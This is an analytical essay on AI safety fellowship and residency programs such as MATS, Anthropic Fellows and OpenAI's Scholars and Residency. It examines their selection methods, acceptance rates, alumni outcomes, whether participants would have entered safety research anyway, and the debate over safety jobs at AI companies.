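MATS's acceptance rate fell because applications grew much faster than the program. If the 33 percent rate refers to the 31 people who became fellows in summer 2022, about 94 people applied. In 2025, a 4.3 percent rate with about 100 places implies about 2,300 first-stage applicants. On these rough figures, places tripled while applications rose about 25-fold.

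People disagree about whether the fellows got better over those years, and the acceptance rate isn't enough to tell. MATS's leadership points to rising mentor ratings, better scores on coding tests and stronger job placements. Critics in the field reply that the typical fellow has become less interested in why AI might threaten humanity. They add that the acceptance rate would also fall if the program's prestige had begun to attract people who mainly want a well-paid machine learning job. Both sides could be right, because many mentors now want people who can run experiments, and a coding test doesn't measure judgment about which risks matter.

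A rejection also doesn't always mean that the applicant fell short. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "near misses", who would have been a good fit if there had been room, from people who need more training, people with little prospect of getting in, and people who applied to the wrong track. It treats people who could not get a visa or come at the right time as a separate group. The acceptance rate counts all these rejections the same way. If near misses are common, the rate mostly reflects a shortage of places. A program could find out by counting how many rejected applicants it would have accepted with twice the money and mentors. That number would help a funder more than the acceptance rate does, because it indicates whether a bigger grant would fund more good fellows or only weaker ones.

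### What each program looks for

Google and Facebook designed their residencies for people without a background in AI. In a flyer for the 2018 class, Google (2017) invited both people with research experience in another field and people with little research experience "but a strong desire to do more". Facebook AI (2019) told applicants they didn't need a degree in machine learning or even computer science.

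OpenAI put "impact on you" at the top of its criteria for the first Scholars class. It wanted to know why the grant and the mentor would help an applicant achieve something they otherwise couldn't. Self-motivation and communication came next, then technical skill, because a scholar with a stronger technical background could spend more of the three months on deep learning itself. When OpenAI introduced the eight scholars, it mentioned their technical aptitude, personal stories and initiative. It didn't mention the impact criterion, so an outsider can't tell how much it counted.

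OpenAI's Residency looks for people who are already good at something other than AI. Hehir said that the technical bar is as high as for permanent staff but is based on mathematics and programming instead of advanced machine learning. Applicants have separate interviews because the usual ones would favor people trained in AI. She advised anyone whose main research was already in AI to apply for an ordinary job. OpenAI has no formal education requirement for residents and has taken professional poker players because they were good at statistics. Even if OpenAI published an acceptance rate for the Residency, it would be a poor guide to how residents compare with MATS fellows, because a strong machine learning researcher might be wrong for the Residency and an obvious choice for MATS.

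Anthropic and OpenAI describe what they want from safety fellows in nearly the same terms. Anthropic cares "much more about your ability to execute on research" than about credentials, and OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of credentials. In its job posting, Anthropic also says it wants people who are motivated to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and to move into safety research full-time.

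MATS looks for the same motivation and describes the ideal preparation in more detail. Its ideal applicant understands AI safety about as well as someone who has finished an introductory course in it, and has research experience, generally at postgraduate level for the technical tracks. MATS encourages people who meet only some of these criteria to apply, which helps overlooked candidates but also lowers the acceptance rate.

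MATS selects in three stages, which for the January 2027 round ran from September to November:

1. Everyone fills in a general form, takes the reasoning test and gives the names of two references.
2. Applicants to the empirical track, for people who run experiments, take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Those who pass choose and rank the streams they want to join. People in the other tracks go straight to choosing streams.
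3. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to work with. MATS then matches the two sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer.

Because mentors choose for their own streams, MATS's overall acceptance rate of 4.3 percent is an average over many small competitions. The chance of admission may be much lower for someone who applies to a famous mentor and much higher for someone with a rare skill that a less popular stream needs. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for its winter 2026 round.

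After admission, fellows who want the extension need their mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of their work. About 75 percent of fellows continue. At that rate, 3.2 percent of first-stage applicants in summer 2025 would get a place in the full program. This figure is the better one to compare with a year-long residency, but not with OpenAI's three-month Scholars program.

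Programs also differ in how much feedback they give rejected applicants. OpenAI gives no individual feedback on its technical tests for the Residency. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and according to the forum post, one person who reached the third stage got long, personal comments on their work test. Applicants who plan to reapply may value such feedback more than slightly better odds.

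### The strongest applicants or those who would gain most

OpenAI's "impact on you" criterion is close to what economists call a counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants do in a program and what they would have done without it. A program that picks the strongest applicants may produce excellent research and still have little effect if those people would have done the work anyway.

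Suppose we could score what a person contributes to safety research in a year. Ines, an experienced engineer, would score 80 without a fellowship and 90 after one. Tom, who is new to research, would score 30 without a fellowship and 60 after one. A program that picks the strongest applicant would take Ines and add 10 points, while a program that picks whoever would gain most would take Tom and add 30.

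The example favors Tom only if every point is worth the same, which may not be true in research. If a result has to reach 70 before anyone else can build on it, Tom's extra 30 points are worth nothing that year, while Ines's extra 10 still count. Tom might pass 70 later, but a program of three or four months will have ended by then. He would probably also need more of his mentor's time, which was the reason SERI gave for turning away strong applicants rather than risk admitting weak ones.

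Ability is also easier to measure than need. A program can watch someone write code for four hours, but it has no way to observe what they would have done without the fellowship. And once applicants know that need counts, they have a reason to exaggerate it.

These are good reasons to set a minimum standard of ability, but they don't justify ranking everyone above it by ability alone. A gifted physicist might stay in physics and score 0 without a fellowship, but score 85 after one. She is weaker than Ines, but admitting her adds more than eight times as much. The Residency's preference for people outside AI is a good way to find her, although OpenAI then assigns residents to whatever its teams need, which may have nothing to do with safety. MATS and Anthropic look for commitment to safety, which makes it more likely that she would stay in the field. But the most committed applicants are also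 the most likely to enter the field without a fellowship.

If a program aims to increase the number of safety researchers, it makes sense to test ability first and then, among those who pass, favor people who would probably not do safety work otherwise. Asking applicants whether they would do it anyway won't help much, since they can easily tell which answer would win them a place. An offer from another safety program is better evidence, because someone who has one will probably enter the field anyway.

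## What participants did next, and how many became safety researchers

A program's choice of applicants should be judged by what those people do afterwards. Most programs publish something about papers and hires, which are the easiest results to count. Fewer have counted the participants who went into safety research, and none seems to have shown how many would have done so without the program.

### Papers and hires

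According to Metz and Liu, Google's first 27 residents had published more than 30 papers at leading machine learning venues by July 2017, a year after they arrived, and had another 18 under review. Experienced co-authors deserve some of the credit, as they do for the residents' first 21 submissions. One of the papers, on using reinforcement learning to spread a neural network across several devices, had ten authors, two of them residents. Many residents stayed at Google Brain as employees and others started doctorates, but Google gave no number for either group.

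OpenAI reported hiring more precisely for some classes than for others. Schiavo and colleagues reported that it hired all six Fellows from the fall 2018 class. After the previous class, also of six, OpenAI wrote only that it was hiring "a number of our Fellows". Companies have a reason to publish a 100% hiring rate and stay vague about a lower one, so published rates are probably higher than average. For the first Scholars, OpenAI used a looser measure, saying that all eight would "work or teach within machine learning".

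OpenAI reported about 20 hires from the programs when it announced the Residency. If they made up one in six of its technical staff, that staff numbered about 120. The share depends on the size of the company as well as the success of the programs, since the same 20 people would have been one in 60 of a staff of 1,200. OpenAI didn't say how many people had taken part, so the number of hires doesn't show what share of participants it hired.

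More than 80 percent of the first Anthropic Fellows produced papers, according to Built In, and 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer. By fall 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic said over 65 percent had published work from their fellowship. Over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on safety. The newest fellows had had little time to publish, so the lower publication figure doesn't prove that the program got worse.

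Early cohorts tend to make a program look better than it is. In a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, one more person writing a paper raises the share who do so by 7 to 10 percentage points. A new program can also pick from people who have been waiting for something like it, and a company can find permanent jobs for six people more easily than for 60. Early participants have also had the most time to finish papers and find jobs.

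*Do application features predict post-program publications*, MATS's 2026 analysis of former fellows' papers, shows that the share who have published depends heavily on how long ago they finished. Of 75 people from the sixth round and its extension, 57 had published something after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 people from the ninth round after about six months. In each round from the fifth to the eighth, people who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish than those who left after the main program. The extra months probably helped, but mentors also had to endorse people for the extension, so stronger researchers were more likely to get it.

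In a 2024 survey by MATS, 68 percent of the alumni who replied had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can publish without peer review. Although some of those posts have been influential, the 68 percent figure is not comparable with a count of conference papers.

### Counting the safety researchers

The figure MATS quotes most often is that 80 percent of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. It also says that 10 percent of alumni co-founded organizations in the field, a group that overlaps with the 80 percent. MATS used both figures in the call for its ninth round. In the next call, it dropped the cutoff date and wrote that about 80 percent of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". A June notice on the academic mailing list DMANET (2026) restored the cutoff and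 gave the same two percentages. The cutoff makes sense, since more recent alumni may still be in the extension or looking for work. But MATS did not explain in any of these notices how it counted alumni, or whether a doctoral student who works partly on safety would qualify.

Its alumni surveys give more detail about who answered.

| MATS figure | Who replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey of the first four programs | 72 people, or 46% | 78% doing alignment research |
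| Follow-up of the spring 2024 extension, about five months later | 18 of 36 people | 61% full-time on safety, another 22% partly |
| Survey in the third quarter of 2025 | 123 people; response rate not stated | High, but the published figures conflict |
| Recruiting notices, 2025 and 2026 | Not stated | 80% in safety or security |

The 78 percent in the 2024 survey is weaker support for the recruiting figure than it appears, because only 46 percent of alumni responded. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni in total. About 56 of those who replied were doing alignment research, so the true share could range from 36 percent, if none of the other 85 alumni were, to 90 percent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share was probably below 78 percent, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The 78 percent also includes 29 percent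 who were doing research independently, which is often less secure than a job.

MATS later surveyed and interviewed the people in its spring 2024 extension. They had already passed a second selection, yet three of the 18 who replied were unemployed five months later. Most had aimed for jobs at leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned such a move and achieved it. With only 18 replies, each person accounts for more than five percentage points. The follow-up is still useful because MATS reported its failures in detail and proposed better career coaching in response.

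The 2025 survey reached more people, but its results are harder to use. In an analysis by MATS, a table gives the share of each cohort's respondents working at AI safety organizations as 83 to 100 percent, while the text gives it as 50 to 80 percent or more. Replying was voluntary, and people with good outcomes were more likely to reply, so MATS (2026) advised readers to treat the results as an upper bound.

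Anthropic's figure of over 35 percent is probably a low estimate of the share of fellows who went into safety work, since it covers only those who joined Anthropic. The company says it has helped "many more" into safety work elsewhere but gives no number.

OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind do not seem to have published how many participants became safety researchers, so the alternative is to trace people by name. One clear case is Jonathan Ward, who was a Scholar and then a Fellow. OpenAI said in its Residency announcement that he would return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on its Alignment team. The announcement quoted two other alumni, neither of whom worked on safety. Christina Kim was a software engineer on the applied AI team, and Christine McLeavey managed the team for multimodal systems, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

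Sam McCandlish was one of the first six Fellows and studied how much experience and training time a system needs to reach a given score. He later co-founded Anthropic, which does a great deal of safety research but also builds some of the most capable models, so whether he counts as a safety researcher depends on the definition. OpenAI lists Alethea Power and Kamal Ndousse in its 2020 class of Scholars. Power's project was about grammar in a language model, and Ndousse's was about how AI agents learn from one another. The list doesn't show what they did after the program.

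Project topics are a poor substitute for career records, because participants could have moved into or out of safety research afterward. Two of the seven projects in that 2020 list fall within safety research. Jorge Orbay measured how interpretable some game-playing models were, and Pamela Mishkin studied small changes to text that mislead language models.

Even a long list of alumni working in safety would not show what share of participants went into the field. A search for them would find people whose safety jobs are public and miss those who left research quietly. If one member of a class of nine is a known safety researcher and nobody has looked up the other eight, the rate could be anywhere from 11 to 100 percent. To calculate it, a researcher would have to check every member of a class at the same point after the program, apply one definition of safety work and report how many people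 they could not find. OpenAI named many of its Scholars and Fellows, so an outsider could do this for some classes in a few days.

### What would have happened without the program

Even if exactly 80 percent of MATS alumni work in safety, a funder can't tell from that figure how many of them do so because of MATS. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programs, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. She is a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety and had not attended any of the programs.

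MATS argues that the field needs more people. In its call for the January 2027 round, it described its purpose as solving a "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they lacked, and they described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, organizations prefer to hire people who need little supervision.

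In the interviews, employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone whose judgment they know. This favors MATS, because a fellowship gives mentors months to assess a participant. In the 2025 alumni survey, 30 people said MATS had strengthened their resumes and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. But some employers said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others would have preferred four-week trials of many more people.

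But the interviews also weaken the simple version of the talent argument. If organizations cannot supervise the juniors they already have, training more will not help much until some of them become senior. Employers also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. MATS chose the organizations and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, so the interviews can't show how large the shortage is. The findings are still more persuasive than a recruiting notice, because they are awkward for MATS, which trains juniors.

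To judge the effect of a placement, Thomas-Walters asks whether the person would have got the job without the program and whether the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. If either answer is yes, the program has not added a researcher to the field.

Her most striking evidence that participants might have entered the field anyway comes from MATS's own 2024 survey, in which 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argues that people this motivated were likely to reach the field by themselves, so MATS may be mistaking its skill at picking people for its effect on them. Applications do partly predict who publishes. In MATS's analysis of papers, a statistical model using only application data compared pairs of fellows, one who had published and one who hadn't, and correctly identified the one who had about three times out of four. MATS tested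 the model on the same people it had used to build it, which overstates its accuracy. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show that MATS had no effect, because a program could double everyone's chance of publishing without changing who was most likely to publish.

MATS reports that when participants in its winter 2023–24 program were asked what they might have done instead, 24 percent mentioned alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent mentioned alignment research with one, and 21 percent mentioned a technology company outside alignment. People could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 percent named alignment research. These answers suggest that MATS drew some people into the field and gave a mentor to others who were already heading there.

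In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This result is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. Ten percent said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. These are guesses by people who liked the program and can't know what would have happened without it.

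Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have arrived eventually. Kidd had earlier argued that researchers take a long time to train and often need an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. He thinks that without MATS, many would move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

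A program can help the field as much by getting people into safety work sooner as by recruiting people who would never have entered. Bringing 100 people into full-time safety work six months early adds 50 person-years of research, the same as recruiting ten people who each work in safety for five years. Anyone who expects very powerful AI soon will value the earlier months even more. But supporting Kidd's argument would require evidence of how much sooner participants started safety work, which an 80 percent placement rate doesn't provide.

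Employers might have found someone equally good without MATS. The best evidence that the program made a difference comes from alumni who founded organizations, because a new organization can create jobs instead of filling existing ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has said that the organization "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus said that its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. As MATS alumni, both may be biased in its favor, but founders are in a good position to know how their organizations began.

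#### A test using rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected. Their abilities should be nearly equal, so any difference in their later careers would be mostly due to the program. She would use public profiles to check who worked full-time on safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a second measure. Programs already have application scores, but they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them for research.

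MATS is better placed than most programs to compare applicants just above its cutoff with those just below it. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list, according to MATS. Its analysis also found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The order of candidates near the cutoff is therefore partly luck, which makes the two groups easier to compare fairly.

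The groups are still small. If 80 percent of the 120 and 65 percent of the 63 later worked in safety, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Pooling several programs would reduce that margin. Some people on the waiting list would also join another fellowship, and for them the study would compare MATS with its competitors rather than with no program.

A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, objected in the discussion that programs may exist mainly for their few best participants, and that a study of borderline candidates doesn't measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best candidates are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems right for getting a job, but less so for founding an organization, because meeting the right co-founder could change what even an exceptional person does. The study would therefore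 be more useful for deciding whether a program should add ten places than for deciding whether it should exist.

Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that weaker matches could waste their time when there may be only a few years left before AI matches people at most work. He also said that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to random selection, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants are doing now. Kidd pointed out that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has made detailed evaluations of MATS, but it has not published them.

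### Safety jobs at AI companies

All these counts treat a safety job as a gain for safety. Some people in the field dispute that when the employer is also racing to build more powerful AI.

The simplest worry is that people train in safety and then work on making AI systems more capable. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one person in 72 (1.4 percent) reported doing this, and counting two people who replied late would raise it to three in 74. MATS originally reported 7 percent, but corrected the figure after finding that it had included people from outside the period covered. People who had moved to capabilities work may have been less willing to answer, so the true share could be higher.

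Work labeled as safety research can also help a company build or sell its products. Kidd mentioned "serious disagreement" over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, has been good or bad for safety. The technique makes models better at doing what people ask, and so more useful to customers. Similarly, Anthropic used a fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks to make a released model harder to misuse. If the company would otherwise have delayed the release, the method also helped get a more powerful model out sooner.

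Supporters of lab jobs reply that some safety work is possible only inside these companies. The people MATS interviewed said that engineers adding safeguards to a working product have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and that nobody can study this properly from outside. But labs mostly fill those jobs with engineers they already employ. Former fellows have a better chance of getting research jobs, where whether the work must be done inside a lab depends more on the project.

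The objection about labs conflicts somewhat with the objection that graduates would have entered the field anyway. If a graduate would have taken the same job at Anthropic without a fellowship, the fellowship neither added a safety researcher nor sped up Anthropic. If the fellowship did change that person's career, its effect depends on what they do at the company and who would have done it otherwise. A critic could still hold both objections by believing that programs make no difference to most participants but draw a few into harmful jobs.

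Published figures are too coarse to show how many participants became safety researchers. MATS says more than 200 alumni work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and a government institute. In 2024 it said it was researching where each alumnus worked and would publish the results separately. A breakdown by employer and role would let funders apply their own view of lab jobs, which can change whether a program appears to do good or harm. For example, someone who thinks safety work at leading labs does more harm than good would count the 35 percent of fellows who joined Anthropic against the program.
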